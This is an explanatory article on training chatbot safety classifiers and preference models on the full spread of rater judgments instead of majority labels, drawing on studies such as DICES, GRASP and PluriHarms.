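# Training Language Models on Diverse Safety Judgments Instead of One Majority Label

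## What is lost when many safety ratings become one label?

To build safer chatbots, developers can train them on diverse safety judgments, keeping the disagreement among the people who rate replies instead of reducing their ratings to a single label. A chatbot is a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next) that has been trained further to hold a conversation. Part of that further training depends on raters, whom many papers call annotators, who judge whether a prompt or reply is safe. Raters often disagree. The standard practice is to collect several ratings for each item and train on the majority label, the one most raters chose, as if all of them had chosen it.

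To keep the disagreement, a developer can train on the label distribution, which is the share of raters who chose each label, for example 60% safe and 40% unsafe. Other methods model each rater separately or give extra weight to particular groups. Researchers in natural language processing have debated such methods since the mid-2010s, at first for tasks unrelated to chatbots.

### How ratings train a chatbot

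After its first round of training, a language model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a large model that completes a sentence about who was US president in 2006 with the right name, then continues with dates and unrelated legislation. Developers turn such a model into an assistant in later stages, called post-training, and can use safety ratings at several points in the process.

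Many developers run a safety classifier alongside the chatbot, a separate model that reads a prompt or a reply and outputs a probability that it is unsafe. They train the classifier on thousands of labeled items. For each item, they treat the label as correct and adjust the classifier's parameters so that it gives that label a higher probability.

Ratings can also shape the chatbot itself. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model example prompts with good replies and adjust it to make each next word of those replies more likely. They can use safety ratings to choose the examples, keeping replies that raters judged safe, such as a polite refusal, and leaving out those judged unsafe. The model therefore learns what particular good replies look like, but gets no examples of what to avoid.

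Developers train a reward model on preference pairs, each made up of two replies to one prompt, with a rater's choice of the better one. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the reply's score. Training raises the score of the preferred reply relative to the other. In the most common version, the gap between the two scores determines the predicted probability that a judge would prefer one reply to the other, so a gap of zero means a 50% chance. The developer then has the chatbot write many replies, scores them with the reward model, and uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make high-scoring replies more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It normally includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*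 (2025) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on familiar kinds of reply, and without the penalty the chatbot may settle on a single high-scoring answer.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses the same preference pairs without a separate reward model. Each training step adjusts the chatbot to make the better reply in a pair more probable relative to the worse one.

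Lambert describes how much of the newest post-training uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. A program cannot check in the same way whether a joke is offensive, so safety training still depends on a person's judgment or on a model that imitates it.

### Why developers settle on one label

In their usual form, all these methods need one answer per item, such as safe or unsafe, or a choice between two replies. When several people rate an item, developers therefore take a vote. For *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training safety classifiers, 12 people produced 86,736 ratings, at least three for each item, and the developers reduced them to safe or unsafe by majority. *WildGuard* (2024), a moderation tool, did the same for a test set that began with 1,725 prompts and replies. Three people judged each one, and items on which no two of them agreed were removed. With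 three raters and two labels, at least two raters always agree, so this filter can only remove items where raters had a further option or gave no answer. Most annotation tasks use three to five raters per conversation, according to *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023).

Developers have good reasons to use majority labels, which are cheap and simple and give everyone a clear target. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) argues against relying on them but concedes that keeping every rating has drawbacks: more raters cost more money, standard learning methods expect one label, and developers have trouble scoring the finished model when there is no single right answer.

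Voting also reduces random error. Raters misread, get tired and sometimes click at random to finish faster. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) observe in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that worry about spam and inattention is a main motive for combining ratings. Suppose every item has a right answer and each rater independently gets it wrong 20% of the time. The majority label is then wrong about 10% of the time with three raters and about 6% with five. This large gain from a simple method depends on both assumptions. If raters disagree because they hold different views, there is no error to cancel, and adding raters only makes it more certain that the larger group's view wins.

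*Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports an experiment in which people re-rated prompts from WildGuard's dataset on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful. After the scale was collapsed to two labels, 27.5% of the prompts had a different label from the original. A classifier trained on the new labels scored 0.811 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, against 0.800 with the old ones. That is a surprisingly small gain for so many changed labels. Because F1 measures agreement with single labels, it cannot show how well the classifier handles contested prompts. The paper defends collapsing the scale on the ground that raters agreed most at its two ends. Both raters chose the same extreme in about 40% of the rating pairs compared. In the rest, at least one rater chose a middle value or the two chose opposite extremes.

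### Ten raters and one joke

Suppose a chatbot writes a joke about a religion at a user's request. Six of ten raters call the reply safe and four call it unsafe. The developer's rule for handling these ratings determines what information the model receives in training.

| Rule | What training receives | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority label | "Safe" | Any sign that someone objected |
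| Average (safe = 0, unsafe = 1) | 0.4 | Who objected |
| Label distribution | 60% safe, 40% unsafe | Who objected |
| Keep only unanimous items | Nothing | The item itself |

Under the majority rule, the joke gets the same "safe" label as a reply about the weather that all ten raters rated safe, and the two labels have equal weight in training the classifier.

An average preserves more information than a majority label. When raters have only two labels, coded 0 and 1, the average carries the same information as the full distribution, since an average of 0.4 means that 40% of them objected. On a longer scale, different distributions can have the same average. Suppose 0 means completely safe and 3 means completely harmful. Six ratings of 0 and four of 3 average 1.2, and so do eight ratings of 1 and two of 2. The first panel is sharply divided, while the second mostly agrees that the joke is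 slightly harmful, but a model trained on averages gets the same target for both.

Keeping only unanimous items removes every contested joke from the training set, so the model has only easy cases from which to learn how to handle contested ones. Basile and colleagues describe a less strict version, in which each item gets at least 12 ratings and is discarded unless the majority is statistically significant. A six-to-four split would be far from significant, since ten coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about three times in four.

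With the usual three raters, the outcome is partly luck. If three people were picked at random from these ten, a majority would call the joke unsafe one time in three. All three would agree one time in five, and the strict rule would then keep the joke as a clear-cut case, usually of a safe reply but sometimes of an unsafe one.

If all four objectors practise the religion that the joke is about, and none of the other six do, the distribution is still 60/40. It would be the same if the four had nothing in common except a dislike of the joke. A developer might reasonably treat a split between the joke's targets and everyone else differently from a difference in taste, but cannot tell the two apart from the distribution alone.

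*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) sorts published datasets by how much information about raters' judgments they preserve. Those that preserve the least contain one label per item. Others give the distribution of labels, or each rater's individual votes under an anonymous number, and a few add what the raters reported about themselves. With individual votes, a developer could notice that the same four people repeatedly object to the same items, but would need the self-reported information to learn that they share a religion.

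The same researchers also measured how well majority labels represent the people who voted. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. In a dataset of emotion labels, 27 of 82 raters had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority on whether a text expressed disgust. About a third of the 1,481 raters in a sentiment dataset had similarly low agreement. White raters in that dataset agreed with the majority somewhat more than Black raters did (0.42 against 0.37 on average, a statistically significant gap), while differences by gender and political leaning were not significant. The racial gap is small compared with the variation within each group, which had a standard deviation of about 0.26. Some of the low agreement is probably due to carelessness too, since these datasets averaged only three or four ratings per item. The figures show that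 the "average rater" behind a majority label can represent many actual raters poorly, but they cover sentiment and emotion, not the safety of chatbot replies.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier result on a classifier of toxic comments. Tested against majority labels, the classifier scored 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its score fell to 0.73 when the test also took account of raters outside the majority. The majority labels had removed the raters' disagreement from the test data as well as the training data.

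### The case against a single truth

The objection to single labels began with medical sentences. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) asked online workers what relation a sentence expressed between two terms, such as whether a drug treats a disease or causes it. One sentence said that DDT was used in the Second World War, when antibiotics were in short supply, to control the insects that carry typhus. A careful reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, but a quick reader could miss this because the sentence doesn't state it, and the workers disagreed. They all agreed on a sentence that plainly called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, so the amount of disagreement measured how clear a sentence was.

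Aroyo and Welty listed seven myths about human annotation, including the beliefs that every example has one correct reading, that disagreement is bad, and that one rater is enough. They instead showed each sentence to 15 to 20 workers and recorded how many chose each relation. The pattern of answers was not stable with fewer than about 15 workers. Medical experts agreed with one another on only 30% of the sentences, so using experts did not produce a single truth either. Aroyo and Welty still flagged workers as low quality if they persistently disagreed with everybody, rather than accepting every odd answer as a point of view.

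They also concluded that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative, but data on ambiguous sentences cannot support such a broad claim. Their narrower finding, that the pattern of disagreement carries information about the item, does not depend on a theory of truth, and later work builds mostly on this finding.

By 2021 the objection was known as perspectivism. In the weak version described by Basile and colleagues, researchers collect many ratings and weigh them carefully but may still reduce them to one label. In the strong version, they keep all the ratings through training and evaluation. A related Perspectivist Data Manifesto calls for researchers to publish ratings without combining them first. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) argues that reducing people's beliefs to one label defeats the purpose of a dataset built to survey those beliefs.

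The scope of the argument is still disputed. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), which studies reactions to political images, presents strong perspectivism as a view about evaluative questions, under which factual questions still have a right answer. Basile and colleagues extend it to medicine, citing a kappa of only 0.25 among specialists grading ovarian cancer slides. But a tumour has a grade, or at least a future course, regardless of what specialists think. Their low agreement is a reason to collect more and better opinions, though it does not seem to be a reason to train on all of them equally. Whether a joke demeans believers seems more like an evaluative question.

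Fleisig and colleagues point out that confusing two meanings of "biased" has made the majority label seem more neutral than it is. In statistics, a rater is biased if their answers are far from the average, while in ordinary speech the word means prejudiced. The four raters who objected to the joke are biased in the statistical sense, but that doesn't mean they are prejudiced, and they may know something about the joke that the other six do not.

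Research on learning from annotator disagreement now has its own workshop series, which reached its fourth edition in 2025. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) reports on the third round of a competition in this area. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) reviews more than 110 works and finds that the field is moving from estimating one hidden true label towards predicting the whole distribution of labels.

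### Predicting a spread and choosing a reply

A model can predict a spread of opinions perfectly and still have to give one reply. If a classifier predicts that 40% of raters would call the joke unsafe, the company that runs the chatbot must still show the joke or block it. A cut-off at 50% lets it through and a cut-off at 30% blocks it, but the ratings don't determine which cut-off is right. The same problem arises in preference training. If six of ten raters prefer the joke to a refusal, a reward model fitted to all ten votes will score the joke only slightly higher, but a chatbot that maximises the score will still tend to write the joke.

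Gordon and colleagues argue that decision-makers need to know who disagrees and why, as well as how many people do. They had 18 online community moderators choose whose judgments should count, and the choices changed 14% of the classifier's decisions. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, accept that combining judgments is useful when a system must choose one action. They object that developers then mistake one broadly acceptable reply for a representation of what people think.

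*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) proposes three ways for a chatbot to handle a spread of ratings, and most later work uses its terms. For example, a user might show the chatbot the joke and ask whether it is acceptable.

Under Overton pluralism, the chatbot presents the range of reasonable answers in one reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. The chatbot might explain that many people would hear harmless teasing, while many believers would hear mockery of something sacred. It does not have to report the 60/40 split. Somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a careless choice produces false balance.

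Under steerable pluralism, the chatbot adopts a particular perspective when the user asks for it. If the user asks how a practising believer would see the joke, it answers "unsafe" and gives reasons that such a person would recognise. It answers "safe" if the user asks for the view of the other six. This approach risks stereotyping believers, because agreement among four of them about one joke does not show that everyone in their religion would agree. Developers must also decide which perspectives the chatbot should refuse to adopt.

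Distributional pluralism means matching the population's spread of answers. In a hundred separate conversations, the chatbot would call the joke safe about sixty times and unsafe about forty. This suits a model that stands in for survey respondents, but it is a poor fit for safety decisions. Sorensen and colleagues themselves say that randomness is undesirable where behaviour needs tight control. A chatbot that agreed to write the joke 60% of the time would give it to 94% of users who asked three times. Matching the total can also hide errors about groups, as when a model correctly predicts a 40% chance of objection overall but wrongly predicts the same chance for believers and non-believers.

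Of these aims, Overton pluralism has received the least research. Wu and Bodhwani's review classified 29 papers that stated both an aim and a real group of people to measure it against. Counting some papers under more than one aim, they found 18 for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable and 4 for Overton. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give replies that present several viewpoints, whereas an earlier system needed several community-specific models and another to merge their answers.

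Sorensen and colleagues also suspected that ordinary post-training narrows the spread of a model's answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions from opinion surveys and a personality test before and after such training, and measured the distance between the models' answers and people's answers, where 0 is a perfect match. For Google's Gemma 7B on the opinions of Americans, the distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52. It also rose in every other comparison except GPT-3 on the personality test, where the researchers could not be sure which version was untrained. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) lists later studies that also found less varied output after RLHF, for example in co-writing.

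The comparison does not establish the cause. Post-training changes a model in many ways at once, and none of these tests replaced majority labels with the full set of ratings while holding everything else fixed. For example, learning to answer firmly would make a model's answers less representative of a divided public even if its raters had never disagreed.

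## How much do raters disagree about safety, and what predicts it?

The case for keeping every rating depends on how often people disagree about safety and on whether their disagreement follows a pattern. Three to five ratings per item are too few to show either. Aroyo and colleagues therefore built DICES, a dataset with 60 to 104 usable ratings for each of 1,340 conversations.

The conversations came from a collection of about 8,000 in which people, at Google's request, tried to provoke LaMDA, one of its early chatbots, into an unsafe reply. Each conversation has at most five turns, and raters judged only the chatbot's last reply, with the earlier turns as context. Because the provocation was deliberate, the results may not hold for everyday chats.

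### The DICES ratings

DICES has two parts. For DICES-990, 173 raters in the US and India each judged some of 990 conversations, answering 24 safety questions about each one. For DICES-350, 123 raters in the US all judged the same 350 conversations on 16 questions. This smaller set is better for comparing groups, because differences between them cannot come from having seen different conversations. The researchers aimed for 120 raters in this set, ten in each combination of three age bands and four ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Latine and White). The final pool of 104 did not quite reach that balance, with 49 raters from Generation Z, the youngest band, and 13 who described themselves as multiracial.

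The questions covered incitement of hatred, misinformation, political affiliation, breaches of company policy such as promoting a brand, and content that could lead directly to serious harm. Raters answered "no", "yes" or "unsure" to each. A rater's overall judgment was "unsafe" if any answer was "yes", "unsure" if there was no "yes" but at least one "unsure", and "safe" if every answer was "no".

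This rule makes the overall judgment sensitive to slips. A rater who clicked "yes" by mistake on 2% of questions would mark about 28% of harmless conversations unsafe with 16 questions per conversation, and about 38% with 24. The rule can also make raters appear to agree when they don't, since two judgments both count as "unsafe" even if one rater objected to a brand endorsement and the other to hatred.

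The researchers removed 19 of the 123 raters from DICES-350 for poor work, using a procedure described in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023). They flagged people who disagreed with others unusually often, kept giving the same answer, or worked unusually fast or slowly, and then checked their answers by hand. Frequent disagreement is a questionable sign of poor work in a study of disagreement, because a careful rater with unusual views would also be flagged. The pool lost 14 of its 61 men but only 5 of its 62 women. It lost no Latine raters, while every other ethnic group lost between three and six.

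The remaining 104 raters produced 36,400 overall judgments, of which just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". These totals would look the same if everyone agreed on which third of the conversations were unsafe, so they do not measure disagreement. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, but works for any number of raters. Alpha between rater groups in DICES-350 was mostly 0.15 to 0.20. At 0.175, two raters picked at random would give the same answer on roughly 57% of conversations, compared with about 48% by chance. *GRASP* cautions that alpha may understate agreement when the pool is large and one answer is much more common than the others.

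### Experts were stricter than the crowd

Each conversation in DICES-350 also has an expert label from Google's trust-and-safety staff, who write the guidelines for raters. One expert judged each conversation, and a pool of five verified the result.

The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of conversations. The expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%. The crowd was more lenient even though the one-"yes" rule pushed its judgments towards "unsafe".

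The researchers selected the conversations to balance safe and unsafe labels, so the 34% is not an estimate for ordinary chatbot traffic. If the experts labeled half of the conversations unsafe, as that selection suggests, the crowd's majority labeled about 60% of that half safe. A classifier trained on the crowd's majority labels would therefore learn a much more permissive standard than one trained on the expert labels. The labels alone are not enough to tell whether the crowd held different values, misunderstood the policy or made mistakes.

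### Separating the conversation, the rater and the group

In one DICES conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Three raters drawn at random from the Black group would produce a majority for "unsafe" 79% of the time, compared with 29% for three from the White group.

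Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, so it cannot show how common such splits are. Comparing percentages across all the conversations would not be enough to show this either, because one person's ratings are not independent of each other. If a group of nine raters happens to include two very strict people, the group will look strict across all 350 conversations, and a simple statistical test will count its 3,150 ratings as independent even though they come from only nine people.

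A multilevel model avoids this error by giving every rater and every conversation its own term. The version in Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2024), *Intersectionality in AI Safety*, can be written as:

score = αᵢ + γⱼ + β₁X₁ + … + βₖXₖ + ε

Here αᵢ is the extra strictness of rater *i* that recorded traits do not explain, and γⱼ is how unsafe conversation *j* seems to raters in general. Each X is 1 if the rater has a particular trait or combination of traits and 0 otherwise, and its β is how much that trait or combination shifts the score. The last term, ε, is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The score is not directly observed, but the model assumes that a rater answers "safe" when it is below one cut-off, "unsafe" when it is above another, and "unsure" in between. In the main model, the estimated cut-offs were 1.11 and 1.36.

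For a White man of average strictness judging an average conversation, with age and education held fixed, the coefficients add up to 0, so he answers "unsafe" only if the noise exceeds 1.36, which happens 8.7% of the time. The coefficient for women is 0.20, so an otherwise identical White woman answers "unsafe" if the noise exceeds 1.16, which happens 12.3% of the time.

The model also has terms for combined traits, which allow the effect of gender to differ between ethnic groups. The table shows their effect, calculated from the published coefficients.

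| Rater | Sum of coefficients | Chance of "unsafe" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White man | 0 | 9% |
| White woman | 0.20 | 12% |
| East Asian man | −0.01 | 9% |
| East Asian woman, without the combined term | −0.01 + 0.20 = 0.19 | 12% |
| East Asian woman, with the combined term | 0.19 − 0.78 = −0.59 | 3% |
| South Asian man | 0.23 | 13% |
| South Asian woman, with the combined term | 0.23 + 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.93 | 33% |

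### What combined traits predict

Homan and colleagues fitted the model to 101,286 ratings by 252 people from both parts of DICES. Neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect alone, but some combinations did. East Asian women called fewer conversations unsafe than East Asian men, while among White and South Asian raters, women were estimated to call more conversations unsafe than men. Analyzing gender alone would have averaged out these differences.

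The estimates are uncertain. The combined term for East Asian women has a 95% interval from −1.46 to −0.13, so the effect could be anywhere from slight to very large. For South Asian women, the interval is −0.07 to 1.08, which includes zero. The 2023 preprint reports that East Asian women are 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, but this figure interprets the coefficient as if the model were logistic, which it is not. The coefficients in the table imply a larger gap, with a 3% probability for East Asian women and 9% for White men.

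Age had a clearer effect. For White men, the coefficients imply a 16% chance of choosing "unsafe" in Generation Z and 6% in Generation X or older. The coefficients, plot and discussion all show younger raters as stricter, although one sentence in the results states the reverse. The pattern did not hold for every conversation. On the lynching reply, 67% of the oldest group chose "unsafe", compared with 55% of Generation Z.

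Other findings depend on very few people. Indigenous raters seemed to respond more strongly to severe content. Their estimated chance of choosing "unsafe" rose from 20% for conversations that experts rated benign to 53% for extreme ones, while for White raters it rose by 11 percentage points. But there were just ten Indigenous raters. Those with no more than a high-school education appeared 3.12 times as likely to report unsafe content, though the interval of 0.79 to 15.71 includes 1, which would mean no difference.

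The South Asian category mixes ethnicity with country, since nearly everyone in it lived in India. The preprint also reports that South Asian raters were especially strict about the DICES-350 conversations. Only US raters judged those conversations, and the category contained five US raters, so this result comes from at most five people.

Some findings may also be due to chance, because the published model has 49 coefficients for combinations of ethnicity with gender, age or the phase of data collection. Multilevel models pull extreme estimates towards the average, but this may not solve the problem as some researchers hope. *Using Shrinkage in Multilevel Models to Understand Intersectionality*, a simulation study, warns that this protection requires assumptions that real data are likely to violate.

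Age, gender, ethnicity and education also seem to explain little of why some raters are stricter than others. In the preprint's model without these traits, about 32% of the variation in the score comes from differences between conversations and 28% from differences between raters, while the remaining 40% is unexplained. If the traits explained why raters differ, adding them to the model should shrink the spread of the individual rater terms. The spread was 0.85 without traits, 0.90 with single traits and 0.81 with combined traits, so it did not clearly shrink.

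That comparison is imperfect, because 44 raters did not report their ethnicity and the models with traits probably exclude those raters. Traits and the phase of data collection together account for 28% to 30% of the variation by a different statistic in the same papers. The two results are hard to reconcile, though differences between raters in India and the US may partly explain the higher figure. The evidence on combining traits is clearer. Homan and colleagues report that models with combined traits predicted ratings about as well as models with single traits.

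### Do members of a group agree with each other?

A group of raters can be stricter than average without sharing a viewpoint, because its members may object to different conversations. The GRASP framework tests for shared views by comparing agreement among a group's members with agreement between members and raters outside the group.

The group association index divides alpha among the group's members by a matching statistic that measures agreement between members and outsiders. An index of 1 means that members agree with each other as much as they do with outsiders, while a higher index suggests a shared perspective.

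Small groups can get a high index by chance, so Prabhakaran and colleagues used a permutation test. They shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters many times and recalculated the index each time. If randomly formed groups of the same size rarely produce a value as extreme as the real group's, chance is an unlikely explanation. Each rater's ratings stay together during the shuffling, so the test doesn't treat them as independent.

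In DICES-350, the nine White men had an alpha of 0.218 among themselves and 0.173 with everyone else, for an index of 1.26. They chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one, which the researchers give as the reason for their high agreement. For the nine Asian women the figures were 0.073 and 0.134, an index of 0.54, so they agreed with other raters more than with each other. In the multilevel result, East Asian women called fewer conversations unsafe on average, but the Asian women in DICES-350 agreed little about which ones were unsafe.

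Neither gender nor age alone produced a significant result. Several combinations of ethnicity and gender did, but only two DICES results remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. These were the index for White men and the agreement of Latine women with raters outside their group. That agreement was unusually high, whereas a distinctive viewpoint would lower it.

Prabhakaran and colleagues conclude that recruiters for this kind of task should prioritize racial and gender diversity over age diversity. That seems a reasonable precaution, but nine White men are few people to base a general rule on, and the multilevel model found a clear age effect. The ranking of groups by agreement also depends on the measure. Aroyo and colleagues found the most agreement among Latine raters when they used alpha, but among White raters when they used the share who chose the most popular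 answer. Group differences were more robust in a larger dataset of offensive social media comments, with raters from eight world regions.

### Prompts explain more than traits

DICES recorded only a few of its raters' traits. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, asked raters much more about themselves and chose prompts on which people were likely to disagree. They started from 5,692 risky prompts in an existing benchmark and had a language model write 11 versions of each, from completely benign to plainly harmful. A search algorithm then selected 150 of the resulting 62,612 prompts that covered a wide range of topics. Nearly two thirds of these came from the three middle levels of harm.

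The researchers recruited 108 people in the US and excluded eight who failed attention checks. Each of the other 100 rated all 150 prompts, giving 15,000 ratings. Raters scored from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be if an assistant answered the prompt helpfully and accurately, without seeing an actual reply. The example for 0 was a question about the weather in Seattle, and the example for 100 was a request for help with child trafficking. Raters also answered questions about their background, moral views, values, empathy and familiarity with AI.

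Raters largely agreed about extreme cases. Among six additional prompts used as a check, the harmful ones received an average rating of 92 and the benign ones 7. Raters disagreed most about prompts that ranged from the middle of the scale to fairly harmful, such as a question about which objects academic studies of self-harm mention most often.

Features of the prompts explained 27.3% of the variance in ratings. Raters gave higher ratings to prompts about direct dangers, such as harm to children, self-harm and crime, than to prompts about social or psychological harm. Traits of the raters explained 2.3% of the variance, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. People who had seen more abuse online or used social media more often gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. Race, religion, income and sexual orientation had no detectable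 effect on their own.

Li and colleagues argue that the study's design limits how much raters' traits could explain, because the prompts range from harmless to very harmful, which creates most of the variation in the ratings. The 2.3% that traits explain is a share of all the variance, including variance between prompts, so traits would explain a larger share of the differences between raters.

Even these small figures may be too high. The regressions on traits have a separate term for each prompt but none for each rater, so repeated ratings from the same 100 people are counted as if they came from many more. With 100 raters, ten traits unrelated to safety would explain about 10% of the differences between raters' average scores by chance. If those differences made up 28% of the total variance, as in DICES, the ten traits would explain about 2.8% of the total by chance, and the 24 predictors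 in the model with combinations would explain about 6.8%. Both numbers are close to what the researchers found. The comparison is rough, because the two datasets use different scales and the researchers' method penalises unnecessary predictors. A test on raters not used to fit the regression would show how much of the effect is real.

Raters' traits also had little effect on how they rated particular topics. The largest effect was an interaction between raters' attitudes to authority and sexual content in the prompt. A difference of one standard deviation in both shifted the rating by 0.036 standard deviations.

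### Does a model learn a person's values or their scoring habits?

Li and colleagues also tested whether language models could predict individual ratings. They gave a model information from 100 of the prompts and measured its average error on the other 50. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, with the scale converted to 0 to 1.

| Information given to GPT-4.1 | Average error |
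| --- | --- |
| No ratings | 0.263 |
| Average ratings of the 100 prompts | 0.254 |
| A written profile of the person's values, inferred from their ratings | 0.233 |
| The person's own ratings of the 100 prompts | 0.196 |

Averaged ratings barely reduced the model's error, but a person's own ratings cut it from 25.4 points to 19.6 on the original scale. Other general-purpose models improved in the same way. Specialised safety models did much worse. WildGuard's yes-or-no labels had an error of 0.403, slightly worse than the 0.386 from random guessing, partly because a yes-or-no label is always far from a rating in the middle of the scale.

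The researchers take the improvement as evidence that a model can learn how each person weighs different harms. A simpler possible explanation is that the model learns how high each person tends to score. Suppose one rater puts the prompts in the same order as everyone else but always scores them 20 points higher. Predictions based on averages will be 20 points too low for this rater every time. A model given the rater's past ratings can add 20 points without having learned anything about which harms the rater cares about.

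Researchers could separate the two explanations by predicting each test rating as the prompt's average rating plus the person's usual distance from the average. If this rule also had an error near 0.196, the language model would have added little. Li and colleagues do not report this comparison. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of about 20 points in people's usual levels would be enough to produce the whole improvement. That spread would be wide, but it is possible on a scale where people choose their own spacing between two extreme examples.

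The written profiles offer some evidence that scoring habits matter. GPT-4.1 wrote each profile from the same 100 ratings, with instructions to infer the person's general values and beliefs. Using the profiles improved on averaged ratings less than half as much as using the ratings themselves did. Scoring habits could explain this gap, because a list of values would not convey that someone rarely scores above 60. Li and colleagues instead suggest that current profiles miss some of what lies behind a person's judgments, which would explain the gap equally well.

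Another of their experiments suggests that raters have real differences of opinion. When the model saw only 10 or 20 of a person's ratings, it predicted their rating of a test prompt better if the examples were for similar prompts than if they were for random ones. If raters differed only by a fixed number of points, any of a person's ratings should have been about equally useful. The advantage did not appear consistently with averaged ratings, so the similarity of the prompts alone does not explain it. However, it had disappeared by 50 examples, and a more complicated habit in using the scale could also produce it. For example, if someone uses only the two ends of the scale, their ratings of similar prompts show which end they will choose.

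The improvement probably reflects both scoring habits and opinions, in unknown proportions. Even the simple rule would not separate them completely, because someone who scores everything 20 points higher may believe that chatbots should be more cautious. A better test would measure whether a model can predict which of two prompts a person considers worse when most people would choose the other, because a habit of scoring high or low does not affect that choice.

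### How far traits can stand for viewpoints

Aroyo and colleagues use demographic traits as proxies for social experiences that are hard to measure directly. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which covers image generators, goes further and calls demographics "a crucial proxy for diverse viewpoints". It reports significant differences between groups over 1,000 prompts, and the differences depended on context.

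Such findings are compatible with the weak predictions from traits in PluriHarms. A group can differ from others on the few items that concern it, even if membership is a weak predictor of a person's ratings in general. Even for the lynching reply, which is a strong case, race predicts individual ratings poorly. Guessing "unsafe" for all 48 Black and White raters would be right 52% of the time. Guessing "unsafe" for the Black raters and the opposite for the White raters would be right 67% of the time, but still wrong about 16 people.

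Traits are therefore more useful for deciding whom to recruit than for predicting what a recruit thinks. Without Black raters, a developer could easily miss the objection to the lynching reply. But adding one Black rater to a panel of three would not reliably reveal it, since 30% of the Black raters did not call the reply unsafe. A developer needs ratings from many members of a group to learn how that group sees a particular kind of reply. One person's earlier ratings would probably predict their judgment better than their age, gender and ethnicity would.

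## Is the disagreement about values, unclear rules or mistakes?

A rater's past ratings can predict the next one because the rater holds steady views, or because the rater misunderstood the instructions and keeps misapplying them. A developer who trains on every rating treats both as opinion. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates three sources of disagreement that call for different remedies.

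Raters may misread the task. Suppose a user asks how to poison a neighbour's dog and the chatbot refuses. A rater is supposed to judge only the reply but marks it unsafe because the request was unsafe. Better training and quality control would fix this.

Raters may disagree because the policy is ambiguous, in which case the remedy is a clearer rule. For example, a rule against "offensive language" does not settle whether a chatbot may quote a slur when a student asks what it means, so two careful raters can apply the rule in opposite ways.

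Raters may also hold different values. The ten raters of the religious joke could all understand the task and the rule and still split six to four over whether mocking a faith does harm. Training the raters and redrafting the rule will not remove that split, so the developer has to decide how the chatbot should accommodate it.

Oesterling and colleagues concede that ambiguity in rules can't be cleanly separated from disagreement about values. They cite a phrase from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models about encouraging "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Anyone who makes that wording precise has to choose whose idea of equality to use. Similarly, a developer who allows slurs in language lessons has decided that the student's understanding matters more than the offence to some readers.

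Precise rules can also get raters to agree without making their labels valid. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes how researchers at UCLA defined television violence so exactly that their raters agreed well. But the definition put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as an action crime show, which few viewers would accept.

### Inferring a rater's rules from their labels

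Asking raters to explain every label is expensive, and people often cannot accurately report how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each rater's rules from the labels alone, using what they call Annotator Policy Models.

The researchers first had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, read texts from BeaverTails, an existing safety dataset, and list the words and phrases relevant to safety. They then removed near-duplicates, grouped the rest and had GPT-4o name each group. For example, "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition". This left 483 concepts.

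Another program then marks which concepts each text contains, about ten on average. For example, it records whether a text mentions a weapon, but the rater judges whether the mention is harmful.

Finally, the researchers fit a simple model to each rater's labels. In one version, the model is a rule made of "or" and "and". The rule for GPT-4o's own labels called a text unsafe if it mentioned weaponry, or if it mentioned both drug types and the exchange of goods, among other conditions. The other version is a regression:

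log-odds of "unsafe" = b + w₁x₁ + … + w₄₈₃x₄₈₃, with every w ≥ 0

Each x is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise. For GPT-4o's labels, "weaponry" had a weight of 1.33, which multiplied the odds of "unsafe" by about 3.8. "Substances" had a weight of 1.19, so a text with both concepts had about 12 times the odds of a text with neither.

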